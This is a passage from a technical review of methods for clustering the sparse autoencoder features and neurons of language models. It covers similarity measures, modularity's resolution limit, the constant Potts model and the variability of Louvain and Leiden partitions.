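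However, dividing by the frequency of one feature doesn't correct for the frequency of the other. A feature that fires on more than a tenth of all abstracts will exceed a cutoff of 0.1 with a typical feature by chance. Few features are that common, since an average feature in the smallest of these SAEs fires on about 0.5% of abstracts. But the method directs every link from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one, so the features most likely to exceed the cutoff by chance are also the most likely to become parents.

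### When features share a concept but not a direction

Some concepts, such as temperature or color, vary continuously. A language model can represent such a concept as a manifold, a curved shape in activation space along which nearby points have similar meanings. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how SAEs divide up these shapes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the days of the week form a circle, and moving the activations from "Wednesday" toward "Thursday" smoothly shifts the probabilities of the model's answers.

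An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways. It *captures* the manifold if one small, fixed set of features $S$ reconstructs every point $x$ on it to within a small error:

$$\Big\| x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon$$

The set can have at most as many features as there are dimensions in the flat space around the manifold, which is two for a circle. In *shattering*, each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold, for example one feature per day, and hardly any two fire together. In *dilution*, many redundant features cover overlapping stretches, and no small set is enough.

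Two features that capture a circle may point at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero even though they are always used together. Features that shatter a circle tend not to fire together, so a measure based on joint firing will separate them even though they represent the same circle.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore fitted an Ising model, which physicists originally developed to describe magnets. It assigns a probability to every pattern of features switching on and off:

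$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is +1 if feature $i$ fires and −1 if it doesn't. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often the feature fires. Given the states of all the other features, the coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ fire together more often than they would if they were independent, negative if they do so less often, and zero exactly when they are independent. The researchers clustered the absolute values of the couplings with Louvain, so negative couplings also counted as links.

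Taking the other features into account can change the groups considerably. The contract and court features might fire together only because both occur in legal texts. If a general "legal" feature explains the pattern, phi stays high while the coupling falls toward zero. This helps someone who wants to know which features jointly represent one concept, but it weakens the links that someone grouping features by topic needs.

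Avoidance is also hard to detect between rare features. If "Monday" and "Tuesday" each fire on 100 of 10,000 tokens, we would expect both to fire on about one token by chance, so finding none is almost no evidence of avoidance. With a million tokens and the same firing rates, we would expect about 100 such tokens, and finding none would be strong evidence.

### What the manifold experiments found

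Bhalla and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with known answers. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space and added four of them together, plus a little noise, to make each data point. They then trained SAEs with 512 features, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four features could be active, the same as the number of shapes in each data point. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared features, and with many more, the shapes became diluted. The couplings showed the clearest blocks, matching the true shapes, when roughly 8 to 16 features could be active. An SAE's sparsity therefore affects whether the similarity measure can recover the right groups.

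The researchers trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a concept such as temperature or age took far more features than the concept's shape has dimensions. Features for years overlapped, with some firing on years that share a last digit and others carrying information about the decade.

They then compared five similarity measures on three concepts: colors, days and temperature. They used labeled examples to select the three most relevant features for each concept, and computed the similarity of every pair among the nine. A good measure should give high values within a concept and low values between concepts. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the concepts most cleanly, while cosine similarity and the Pearson correlation of activation strengths failed to recover them. Pointwise mutual information, which compares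 how often two features activate together with how often they would by chance, on a logarithmic scale, was not among the two best.

This is weak evidence for choosing a measure. Nine features give only nine pairs within a concept and 27 between concepts, and the researchers judged the result from plots of the similarities and did not compute a score. Colors, days and temperature are also easy to tell apart. A harder test would have included months, dates and times of day.

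The test also didn't examine the main problem with conditional co-activation. The researchers chose all nine features for their relevance to one concept, so the set included no feature that fires everywhere, as a comma feature does. Conditional co-activation is high only for features that fire together, so its success suggests that the selected features often did, which fits dilution better than shattering. The failure of Pearson correlation may not extend to phi, because the test used activation strengths and phi is the Pearson correlation of on/off patterns.

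The more ambitious test ran Louvain on the Ising couplings without labels. It found separate groups for temperature, colors and political bias, and one nobody had looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still call recovery after training "possible but unreliable", because features that respond to several parts of a manifold make it harder to see which features fire together.

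They also compared different SAEs trained on the same layer. The features' directions matched poorly, but their activations matched well when compared only on points from a particular manifold. This supports the idea that groups could be more stable than the features in them. However, they chose the inputs by concept in advance, so the result doesn't show that clustering each SAE's features separately would produce the same groups.

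### Do directions say anything about groups?

Li and colleagues found evidence in 2024 that co-activation and direction agree as measures of similarity. They clustered about 16,000 features of Gemma-2-2B into lobes by which ones fired together in 256-token blocks from 50,000 documents, without using the features' directions. They then tested whether the directions contained information about the lobes.

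In one test, they clustered the features again by cosine similarity and measured the adjusted mutual information between these clusters and the lobes. The result was 954 standard deviations above what they got with shuffled labels. In the other test, they trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction and checked it on features it hadn't seen. The result was 74 standard deviations above what they got with random directions. All five co-activation measures produced a lobe for code and mathematics, and phi agreed best with the feature directions.

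A result such as 954 standard deviations above shuffled labels is strong evidence that two partitions agree, but it doesn't measure how closely they agree. Suppose two partitions each split 16,000 features into equal halves and agree on about 64% of them, where chance would give 50%. Their adjusted mutual information would be only 0.06, but that would still be roughly 950 standard deviations above shuffled labels, because the shuffled scores barely vary with so many features. The tests therefore don't show how often a feature's direction would put it in the wrong lobe.

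The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Directions can contain enough information to separate code from English across thousands of features and still fail to show which three features represent temperature. The studies also use different units of text. In a block of 256 tokens, features for several days of the week can count as firing together even if they never share a token, which favors groups by topic. Showing a real conflict would require running both kinds of test on the same dictionary, with the same unit of text and groups of the same size, and neither study did this. Until someone does, cosine similarity is a reasonable guide to broad regions of a dictionary but a poor basis for claims about small groups.

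### Changing the measure, the cutoff and the text

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* shows how far the choice of measure can change a partition. The study clustered 2,048 features from one layer of GPT-2 into ten groups. It described each feature by a small graph of its own, whose nodes are the 30 most frequent tokens near the feature's strong activations and whose links join tokens that occur together. Two features count as similar if their graphs have similar local structure. The researchers then replaced this measure with others and compared the new groups with the original ones:

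| Similarity measure | ARI with the original groups |
|---|---|
| Same measure, node labels shuffled | 0.618 |
| Cosine similarity of token frequencies | 0.208 |
| Overlap between lists of top tokens | 0.190 |
| Same measure, links removed | 0.088 |
| Cosine similarity of token co-occurrence counts | 0.030 |
| Cosine similarity of feature directions | 0.002 |

Most of these measures describe the same thing, namely the tokens around a feature's activations, and they still lead to very different groups.

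The study also built the small graphs with 12 different settings, combining three window lengths, two numbers of tokens and two minimum counts for a link. It judged stability by purity, the share of features whose type (such as punctuation or letters) matches the majority type in their group. Purity ranged from 0.655 to 0.812. But purity doesn't show whether the same features stayed together, so the 12 settings could have produced quite different groups with similar purity. About 75% of the features had the label "symbolic", so one group containing every feature would score about 0.75, slightly below the 0.760 of the study's main partition.

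The ARI of 0.944 between the original groups and those tested with a corpus of Python code shows that the groups change little when 18 features are removed. According to the appendix, the researchers used the code only to check which features were active. They kept 2,030 of the 2,048 features, took their similarities from the original corpus, and clustered again. Because they didn't measure the similarities again on the code, the result doesn't show that a different corpus would produce the same groups.

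Groups can also depend on the cutoff for keeping a link, which was a correlation of 0.35 in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. The researchers first removed features that fired in fewer than 0.5% or more than 50% of scenes, which left 258 of 384. They also tried two other cutoffs:

| Correlation cutoff | Features in a group | Groups | Group sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 238 | 1 | 238 |
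| 0.35 | 161 | 4 | 64, 36, 34, 27 |
| 0.40 | 128 | 6 | 43, 29, 27, 23, 3, 3 |

The single group at a cutoff of 0.20 shows a weakness of connected components. One link between two groups is enough to merge them. At 0.40, the four driving groups remain, but they keep only 122 of their 161 features, and two groups of three features split off. The number of groups therefore depends on the cutoff, but the distinction between turning left, turning right and driving straight at two speeds is more robust.

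A second clustering method, greedy modularity maximization, supports this. It needs no cutoff, and after the researchers matched its groups to the original ones, 94.3% of the features had the same label. This is better evidence than the same result at a nearby cutoff would be, because a single stray link can't merge two groups under modularity. But both methods used the same correlations and the same frequency filter. Features with very different firing rates can't have a high phi. Among the features that passed the filter, the rarest and the most common could reach a phi of at most 0.08, so neither method can group such a pair through its own link.

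### Grouping features by what they do

None of the measures so far is based on how features affect the model's output. Attribution graphs make such a measure possible because they can trace influence to the predicted next token for a given prompt. Researchers usually simplify these graphs by hand, merging nodes with similar roles into "supernodes". Fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours.

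Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave each neuron two profiles per prompt. The input profile estimates how much each earlier token $x_t$ contributed to the neuron's activation $m$, and the output profile estimates how much the neuron contributed to the score $\ell_v$ of each likely next token:

$$\text{input}_t = x_t \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_t}, \qquad \text{output}_v = m\,\frac{\partial \ell_v}{\partial m}$$

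For two neurons on a given prompt, let $a$ be the cosine similarity of their input profiles and $b$ that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. Their similarity on that prompt is the harmonic mean $2ab/(a+b)$, or zero if both are zero. The researchers averaged this similarity over the prompts in which both neurons appeared.

The harmonic mean is high only if both values are high. If two neurons respond to the same words with a similarity of 0.9, but their effects on the answer have a similarity of only 0.1, an ordinary average gives 0.5, while the harmonic mean gives 0.18. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, the score can fall to zero. This matters for behavior-level groups because, if neurons with opposite effects were switched off together, the resulting changes would partly cancel out.

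Arora and colleagues then applied spectral clustering, which uses the main patterns in a similarity matrix to place similar items close together before dividing them into groups. They set the number of groups by hand. On prompts about state capitals, their method put neurons with entirely opposite effects on the output into the same group for 0.1% of pairs with 16 groups and for none with 64. When they ran k-means directly on the profiles, the figures were 14.4% and 10.3%.

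However, their groups were not sharply separated. The silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1, compares how close an item is to its own group and to the nearest other group. It was 0.07 for 16 groups and 0.19 for 64. One variant of the method scored slightly higher but produced groups of very unequal size, which the researchers considered a drawback. Balanced groups are easier to read, but a model's work may not divide evenly among groups.

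Some groups affected the model's answer in the expected way. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labeled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most of the other groups had little effect when switched off individually.

A language model can also judge which features belong together. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature in an attribution graph of Gemma-2-2B, using five texts that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. GPT-5 mini then grouped the 50 most influential features by their descriptions, assigned the rest in batches, and revised the groups.

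With this method, the similarity measure is partly a set of written instructions. Under these instructions, features that promote a word should stay separate from features that represent it, and grammatical features should usually stay ungrouped. How finely features are grouped should also depend on the prompt. In the Dallas example, Texas can have its own group while neighboring states share one. This makes the graph readable, but the same features could be grouped differently with another prompt or other instructions.

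The automatic groups were compared with human annotations of 15 graphs. In one test, a language model received a description of a group and had to pick its member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups, 80.8% for automatic groups of similar size, and 22.1% for random ones. This test favors the automatic method, which used such descriptions to group the features. In a second test, the language model had to find the five texts out of ten that activate members of the group. It scored 81.8% for human groups, 81.7% for automatic ones, and 54.7% for random ones. The automatic groups are therefore about as coherent as the human ones, but these tests measure coherence only in texts and descriptions, and the model that contains the features may not use them together.

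Patel and colleagues also tested 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as working out that Dallas is in Texas. The method found a group for that step in 97 of them. The annotator, GPT-5 mini, had access to the question and the model's likely answers, so it could infer which step to look for. But that can't explain why suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the correct answer and amplifying them raised it. On arithmetic questions, the groups were too coarse to show the structure that earlier research had found. The method ignores each feature's layer, position in the prompt and influence on other features, so it can easily group features that have similar descriptions but different roles.

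## How the resolution setting decides the size of groups

The same similarity graph can contain a tight group of five coffee features and a loose group of several thousand features for code, so researchers have to choose how finely to divide it. For modularity, the resolution parameter γ controls this. In the original version of modularity, γ is always 1, which in a large graph can merge groups that are easy to tell apart in a drawing.

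### When modularity merges two groups

Modularity compares the links inside each group with the number that chance would put there:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{L} - \gamma\left(\frac{d_c}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of links in the graph and $L_c$ is the number inside group $c$. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and $d_c$ is the sum of the degrees in the group. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second is γ times the share we would expect there if we cut every link in half and rejoined the halves at random, keeping each node's degree the same. For weighted links, sums of weights replace the counts, as Chen, Kuzmin and Szymanski explain in *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015).

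Suppose that $\ell$ links run between two groups with total degrees $d_1$ and $d_2$. Merging the groups turns these links into internal ones, which adds $\ell/L$ to the score. It also replaces $d_1^2 + d_2^2$ in the second term with $(d_1+d_2)^2$, which is larger by $2d_1d_2$. The score therefore changes by

$$\Delta Q = \frac{\ell}{L} - \gamma\,\frac{2d_1d_2}{4L^2} = \frac{1}{L}\left(\ell - \gamma\,\frac{d_1d_2}{2L}\right)$$

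Merging two groups raises the score whenever $\ell > \gamma\,d_1d_2/(2L)$. The fraction $d_1d_2/(2L)$ is the number of links that random rejoining would put between the two groups, so at γ = 1 they merge if they share more links than chance predicts. How densely each group is linked inside makes no difference, but the size of the whole graph does, because $L$ is in the denominator.

In a large graph, the expected number of links between two small groups is below one, so a single link is enough to merge them. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, worked out where this happens. At γ = 1, two groups of equal total degree $d$ with one link between them merge if

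$$d < \sqrt{2L}$$

This is the resolution limit of modularity. It rises with the number of links between the groups, and four links double it.

### Thirty cliques in a ring

Fortunato and Barthélemy illustrate the limit with cliques, which are sets of nodes in which every pair has a link. Take 30 cliques of five nodes each and arrange them in a ring, with one link from each clique to the next. Each clique has 10 internal links, so the ring has 300 + 30 = 330 links. The obvious partition has 30 groups. Its score at γ = 1 is

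$$\frac{300}{330} - 30\left(\frac{22}{660}\right)^2 = 0.909 - 0.033 = 0.876$$

If we merge neighboring cliques into 15 pairs, 15 of the connecting links become internal and the score is

$$\frac{315}{330} - 15\left(\frac{44}{660}\right)^2 = 0.955 - 0.067 = 0.888$$

The wrong grouping, which merges the cliques into pairs, scores higher than the separate cliques because each clique has a total degree of 22, below the limit of √660 ≈ 25.7. A better search algorithm wouldn't fix this, but raising γ would. Once γ is above about 1.36, the one link between paired cliques no longer exceeds γ × 22² / 660, and the separate cliques score best.

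The same arithmetic applies to features. In a graph of 20,000 features with an average of 10 links each, $L$ is 100,000 and the limit is a total degree of about 447. A single link can therefore merge two groups of fewer than about 45 typical features each. The five coffee features could merge with any other small group that has one link to them. They stay separate if none of their links leads outside the group, because merging two unlinked groups always lowers the score.

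Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, may have found a group that was merged because of the resolution limit. They linked GPT-2 features in neighboring layers into a graph of about 300,000 features and searched it for communities with Louvain and Leiden. Many of the groups they show have a clear theme, such as 11 features for the programming language C++, but one group of 24 features combines the names "Allen" and "Adams". With 10 links per feature, the resolution limit in a graph this size would be about 170 features, so modularity could easily merge two small chains of name features over a stray link. The researchers did not investigate the cause, however, and features for two common names might also fire together often enough to belong in one group.

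The review *Community detection in graphs* (2009) warns that when a group's total degree is around $\sqrt{L}$ or smaller, where $L$ is the number of links in the graph, nobody can tell in advance whether it is one community or several. Fortunato and Barthélemy recommend looking inside each group, for example by clustering it separately. If we do this with one pair of cliques from the ring, $L$ falls to 21, and splitting the pair gives a modularity score of 0.45, while leaving it whole gives 0. But a successful split doesn't prove that a group has real subgroups. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) reports that even a random graph with 20 links per node can be cut in two with a score of about 0.17.

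### Why unrelated features can change a group

Because the merging rule depends on $L$, adding nodes in one part of a graph can change the groups in another. *Quality functions in community detection* (Fortunato, 2007) describes two cliques that modularity keeps separate until a second network is joined to the first. The partition with the highest modularity can then put both cliques in one group, even though the cliques and their surroundings are unchanged.

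Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues (2007) calculated such a case in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*. Their graph had four groups of 10 nodes, and at γ = 1 the best partition kept the four apart. When they attached a clique of 60 nodes by a single link, merging all four original groups scored higher than keeping them separate.

Two groups of 30 features, with 10 links per feature and one link between the groups, can stay separate in one graph and merge in a larger one. In a graph of 8,000 such features, the number of links expected between the groups by chance is 1.1, so they stay separate. In a graph of 16,000, the expected number is 0.56, so they merge, even though the 60 features haven't changed. A researcher who trains a wider dictionary, filters out fewer rare features or keeps more links will therefore change the resolution, even if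 γ stays the same. Two studies that both report γ = 1 may have looked at quite different scales.

Raising γ in proportion to $L$ compensates for this, as long as the degrees in the groups stay the same. In the example, γ = 2 in the larger graph gives the same merging rule as γ = 1 in the smaller one. Anyone comparing groups from dictionaries of different sizes should make this adjustment first, because otherwise a difference in resolution can look like a difference in what the dictionaries contain.

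### Why no single value of γ may work

The usual remedy is to try many values of γ. At very low values, all connected nodes form one group, and at very high values every node is on its own. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework*, a 2021 review of brain-network analysis, describes using such a sweep to aim for a particular number of groups or to map the structure at several scales. The smallest group that modularity can separate is inversely proportional to the square root of γ, as Kumpula and colleagues showed, so halving it requires quadrupling γ. In the graph of 20,000 features, γ = 4 lowers the limit from 45 features to about 22.

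A higher γ also breaks up large groups, even cliques, which are as clear as communities in a graph can be. Xiang and Hu (2011), in *Limitation of multi-resolution methods in community detection*, built rings that contain six large cliques and twelve small ones of six nodes each. When the large cliques have 16 nodes, their formulas imply that any γ between about 1.8 and 7.5 finds every clique. When the large cliques have 48 nodes, they break up at a γ of about 6, while the small ones separate only at about 14, so no value finds every clique. Once γ is high enough to separate the small cliques, modularity returns those 12 groups and splits the large cliques into 288 single nodes.

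Loosely linked groups break up even sooner. Lancichinetti and Fortunato give a formula for a graph with two small cliques and one group whose internal links are random. For two five-node cliques and a random group with 10 links per node, the formula implies that no γ can separate the cliques and keep the random group whole once that group has more than a few dozen nodes.

They also tested modularity on artificial networks with known groups of between 10 and 1,000 nodes. The groups were easy to find because only 10% or 30% of each node's links led outside its group. Yet at every γ, modularity wrongly merged or split groups that contained at least 10% of the nodes. The partitions they found scored higher than the correct one, so the errors came from the objective and not the search. Infomap, a method without a resolution parameter, recovered the correct groups. But when the known groups had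 similar sizes (10 to 50 or 20 to 100 nodes), modularity with a well-chosen γ did better than Infomap.

So it matters how much feature groups vary in size. Some of the variation comes from comparing different levels of detail, such as a coffee group inside a much larger group for ordinary English. A separate γ for each level could handle that. But groups at the same level can also differ in size. Shilov and colleagues describe a group of two neurons that suppresses the word "fraction" and a group of 42 for multiplication. They write that "no single resolution is appropriate for every mechanism", as we would expect from the results on artificial networks.

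### The constant Potts model

The constant Potts model removes the dependence on the size of the graph. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, proposed it as an alternative to modularity. If group $c$ has $n_c$ nodes, the best partition is the one that maximizes

$$\sum_c \left[L_c - \gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2}\right]$$

The fraction is the number of pairs of nodes in the group. Merging two groups raises the score if the number of links between them exceeds $\gamma\,n_1n_2$, where $n_1n_2$ is the number of possible links between them. γ is therefore a density. In the best partition, the density of links is at least γ inside each group and at most γ between any two groups. Neighboring cliques in the ring have one of 25 possible links, a density of 0.04, so any γ between 0.04 and 1 keeps them separate, however many cliques the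 ring has.

Traag and colleagues call an objective "resolution-limit-free" if any groups taken from a graph's best partition are still the best partition of their own nodes after all the other nodes are deleted. Modularity fails this test because it merges two cliques in the full ring that it would separate if they were alone. The constant Potts model passes. Adding a block of features with no links to the existing ones can change the existing groups under modularity, but not under the constant Potts model.

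The constant Potts model can't detect groups of every size with a single value of γ, its resolution setting. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, a 2026 study of how to match database records, states that the model can in principle detect "clusters of any size", but this is true only if γ can be changed. Suppose a graph contains a group of 1,000 code features, each linked to 10 others in the group, which is a density of about 0.01. Keeping this group whole requires a γ of at most 0.01. If the same graph also contains two five-feature cliques with one link between them, separating those requires a γ of at least 0.04. Lancichinetti and Fortunato tested the model on their networks with groups of 10 to 1,000 nodes, and it failed to recover the groups even with the best γ they could find.

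The constant Potts model performed very well in tests by Traag and colleagues, but they had calculated γ from the known structure of the test networks, setting it halfway between the density inside the groups and the density between them. Researchers cannot do this for a graph of features, because they don't yet know the groups. Traag and colleagues leave the choice of γ open, calling it "another challenging problem".

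With weighted links, γ is also in the same units as the weights. Shilov and colleagues used the constant Potts model with z-scores as weights and values of γ from 32 to 1,024. Z-scores grow with the number of prompts, so ten times as many prompts would have made them about three times as high, and γ = 256 would have had roughly the effect that γ = 80 has now. The model removes the dependence on graph size, but the effect of a given γ here still depends on the amount of data.

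Some objectives have no γ, such as surprise, which measures how unlikely it is that so many links would fall inside the groups by chance. Traag, Aldecoa and Delvenne (2015), in *Detecting communities using asymptotical surprise*, found that surprise is barely affected by the resolution limit but tends to find too many groups when the true ones are large. They also tested it on nodes in a circle, each linked to its three nearest neighbors on either side. A version of modularity was highest when the circle was split into a few groups, while surprise was highest with many more. The circle has no gaps, so neither number of groups reflects a real division. An objective without a resolution parameter still favors groups of a certain size, but the user can't see or change that preference.

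### When a group survives a wide range of γ

People often argue that a partition is real if it stays the same over a wide range of γ, called a plateau. This argument has a clear justification for the constant Potts model. *Significant Scales in Community Structure* (Traag, Krings and Van Dooren, 2013) proves that a partition which is best at both γ₁ and γ₂ is also best at every value in between. The density within its groups is then at least γ₂, and the density between them is at most γ₁, so a long plateau means a large difference between the two densities.

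They tested this on artificial networks of 1,000 nodes. One had ten groups of 100 nodes, each made up of five smaller groups of 20. When both levels were distinct, the sweep produced two plateaus, one for each level. A purely random graph produced no plateau. Its nodes went almost directly from one large group to single nodes when γ passed the graph's average density. A long plateau is therefore some evidence of structure, though it can mislead in several ways.

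Wrong partitions can have plateaus too. In the ring of 30 cliques, the partition into pairs has the highest modularity for every γ from about 0.45 to 1.36. A researcher who swept from 0.5 to 1.3 would always find 15 groups and might conclude that 15 was the right number. The partition into single cliques stays best over a much wider range, until γ reaches roughly 30, but only a wider sweep would show this. Kumpula and colleagues found the same pattern with 60 cliques, where partitions into groups of two or more neighboring cliques each score best over some range of γ. They warn that a sweep "may find too much hierarchy" for this reason.

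People also often identify plateaus by the number of groups, which can stay the same while the groups change. For example, the two ways to pair up the cliques in the ring both give 15 groups, but their adjusted Rand index is only 0.41. *Automatic detection of multilevel communities* (2022) objects that earlier definitions of a plateau don't guarantee that the partition stays the same throughout. It also disputes that longer plateaus are always more meaningful. One difficulty is that length depends on the scale. A plateau from γ = 0.001 to 0.01 is longer than one from 0.1 to 0.5 on a logarithmic axis, because it covers a factor of ten rather than five, but it is much shorter on a linear axis.

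A researcher can accidentally create a plateau when building the graph. In the driving study, a correlation cutoff of 0.35 left four groups with no links between them. No positive γ could merge these groups, because merging requires at least one link. They would seem extremely persistent, but only because the cutoff had removed the weaker links that might have joined them.

The absence of a plateau is weak evidence as well. A partition of 20,000 features changes as soon as any one group splits or merges, so a single ambiguous group can end the plateau for all the others. When groups differ greatly in size, the correct partition may not score highest at any γ, in which case it has no plateau. Recording the range of γ over which each group's members stay together is more informative. A group that persists as γ changes is distinct within that graph, but a different similarity measure might not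 produce it.

Traag and colleagues suggest choosing γ by a second criterion, significance, which estimates how unlikely it is that groups this dense would appear anywhere in a random graph of the same overall density. In their artificial networks, significance was highest on the plateaus. Using this criterion is better than relying on plateau length alone. But a random graph is a weak baseline for features, because many features activate together in patterns that no one would call a behavior.

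### What feature studies report

Studies of features and neurons differ in how many settings they report:

| Study | What controls group size | Settings reported |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | γ in the constant Potts model | 14, with six pooled for the main results |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* | Correlation cutoff | 3 |
| Arora and colleagues | Number of groups | 16 and 64 |
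| Li and colleagues | Number of groups | 2 or 3 in the main illustrations |
| *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* | Number of groups | 10 only |
| Balcells and colleagues | γ in modularity | No value given |

Only Shilov and colleagues report a real sweep of γ. Balcells and colleagues discuss several choices that affect their groups, including the minimum similarity for a link, but not γ. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* used ten groups in all 12 graph settings, so its results show how stable ten groups are, but not whether ten is a better choice than eight or fifteen.

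Reporting a sweep doesn't settle which result to use. *Topic Is Not Agenda*, a 2026 study of research papers, is unusually open about how it chose. It ran Leiden with the constant Potts model at eight values of γ between 0.000001 and 0.01. At the lowest, one catch-all group absorbed about a quarter of the graph, and at the highest, the groups were too small to match recognizable fields. Three values in between gave similar results, and the researchers chose the one whose largest groups were easiest to label. That is a sensible way to make a readable map, but someone who chooses γ for clear labels can't then cite those labels as evidence that the groups are real. The same applies to groups of features.

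## Why different seeds and algorithms give different groups

Two runs can return different groups even when they use the same similarity graph and γ. Louvain and Leiden improve one partition step by step and stop when no available step raises the score, so the random order of the steps affects the final partition.

### How Louvain and Leiden search

Louvain begins with every node in its own group. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, describe what it does next:

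1. It visits the nodes one by one and moves each to whichever group raises the score most. A node stays where it is if no move raises the score. This continues until no node moves.
2. It merges each group into a single node and adds up the links between groups, which gives a smaller graph.
3. It repeats both steps on the smaller graph, where one move now carries a whole group, until the score stops rising.

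Louvain visits nodes in a random order, which can change the groups it finds. In the ring of 30 five-node cliques at γ = 1, the first round merges each clique into one node. In the next round, the first clique visited joins one of its two neighbors, because they share one link and only 0.73 are expected by chance. A clique whose neighbors have both paired up elsewhere stays alone, because it shares one link with each pair and 1.47 are expected. The order therefore determines which cliques pair up, and most orders leave some without a partner. Later steps don't fix this, because moving a clique from its partner to a lone neighbor loses one link within groups and gains another, so the score stays the same. The ring has 4,610 partitions in which every clique is alone or paired and no two neighbors are both alone. Once a run reaches one of them, no single move or merger raises the score.

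Louvain also has a defect unrelated to ties. The only node linking two parts of a group may move to another group. Each remaining node may still be in the best group for it individually, so none of them moves, and the group is left in two pieces with no link between them. The next step merges both pieces into a single node, which Louvain can't split. In tests on six large networks, Traag and colleagues found that up to 25% of Louvain's groups were badly connected, meaning that splitting them would raise the score, and up to 16% were in separate pieces. Running Louvain again from its own result raised the score but left more groups in pieces. In a feature graph, if a group were in separate pieces, one label would cover two sets of features that are not similar even by the study's own measure.

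Leiden adds a step between moving and merging. It splits each group into well-connected parts and turns the parts into nodes, so that later moves can still separate them. To form these parts, it chooses at random among the mergers that raise the score, favoring larger gains. This adds more randomness. Every group that Leiden returns is connected. After one pass, some groups can still be badly connected, and Leiden had even more of these than Louvain, but their number falls with each further pass. For a large citation network, it took more than 750 passes on average before a pass left the partition unchanged. A study that uses Leiden should therefore report how many passes it ran.

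Leiden doesn't remove ties, however. With enough passes, it guarantees that moving any set of nodes from one group to another cannot raise the score. All 4,610 of those ring partitions meet this condition, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any of them.

### Many different partitions score almost the same

If each clique in the ring can be single or paired with a neighbor, there are 1,860,498 possible partitions. (A ring of three cliques allows 4, a ring of four allows 7, and each longer ring allows as many as the previous two combined.) Each pair adds about 0.0008 to the modularity, so all of these partitions score within about 0.012 of the best two, which pair every clique. Those two have exactly the same modularity, although their ARI is only 0.41. Another 225 partitions, with 14 pairs and two single cliques, score 0.0008 lower.

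*The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) shows that this degeneracy is typical of graphs with many groups. Suppose a graph has $k$ groups with equal total degrees and few links between them. Merging two groups lowers modularity by at most $2/k^2$, which is 0.005 for 20 groups. If the groups form a chain, each of the $k-1$ neighboring pairs can be joined or left separate, so there are $2^{k-1}$ ways to combine them, or 524,288 for 20 groups. If every group is linked to every other, any combination is possible, and 20 groups allow about 52 trillion. These totals include bad partitions, such as the one that merges everything and scores 0. But when Good and colleagues counted only the partitions of a ring of cliques that scored within 10% of the best, the number still grew exponentially with the number of cliques. The best partition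 therefore becomes harder to identify as a graph gains more clear groups.

Nested groups make the problem worse. The best partition might have two groups, one made of subgroups $a$ and $b$ and the other of $c$ and $d$, where all four subgroups have the same total degree. If we instead group $a$ with $c$ and $b$ with $d$, the score changes only by the difference between the number of links joining the old pairs and the number joining the new pairs, divided by the number of links in the graph. In a graph of 100,000 links, if each old pair shares 30 links and each new pair shares 25, regrouping lowers the score by only 10/100,000 = 0.0001, although the two partitions of these features agree no better than chance. Feature splitting may well produce this kind of structure, with narrow features inside topics and topics inside broader topics.

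Good and colleagues also tested real data, the metabolic networks of three bacteria, which map the chemistry of a cell. All three had a broad region of high-scoring partitions with no clear peak. The researchers then checked whether these partitions at least had similar large groups. For the syphilis bacterium, whose network has 482 nodes, they kept the nine largest groups of each partition and merged the rest. The average distance between partitions fell by only 0.05%, so almost all the differences were in the large groups. The two largest groups alone accounted for almost half of the differences.

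Louvain runs show only some of this variety. Good and colleagues compared Louvain with simulated annealing, a slower method that sometimes accepts a worse partition to explore further. Average group density varied less than half as much across Louvain's partitions as across annealing's. Agreement among ten Louvain runs is therefore weaker evidence for a unique answer than it seems.

Good and colleagues advise against trusting the details of any one high-scoring partition unless the search method has been shown to find representative ones. If a conclusion depends on a summary, such as the distribution of group sizes, researchers should check it across many partitions. Algorithms that always return the same partition require particular caution because researchers don't see the alternatives. Good and colleagues also warn against comparing the best modularity scores of different networks, because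 the score tends toward 1 as a network gains groups. They expect modularity to work well on small networks with a few groups that neither overlap nor nest, which probably doesn't describe a graph of thousands of features.

### Near-tied partitions in brain networks

In *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks*, Rubinov and Sporns (2011) searched for near-tied partitions in 18 brain networks. Each network was averaged over the people scanned at one site, with 112 brain regions as nodes and correlations between their activity as links. They ran Louvain 1,000 times on each network, refined the results, tried a million random variations and kept the partitions within 1% of the best score.

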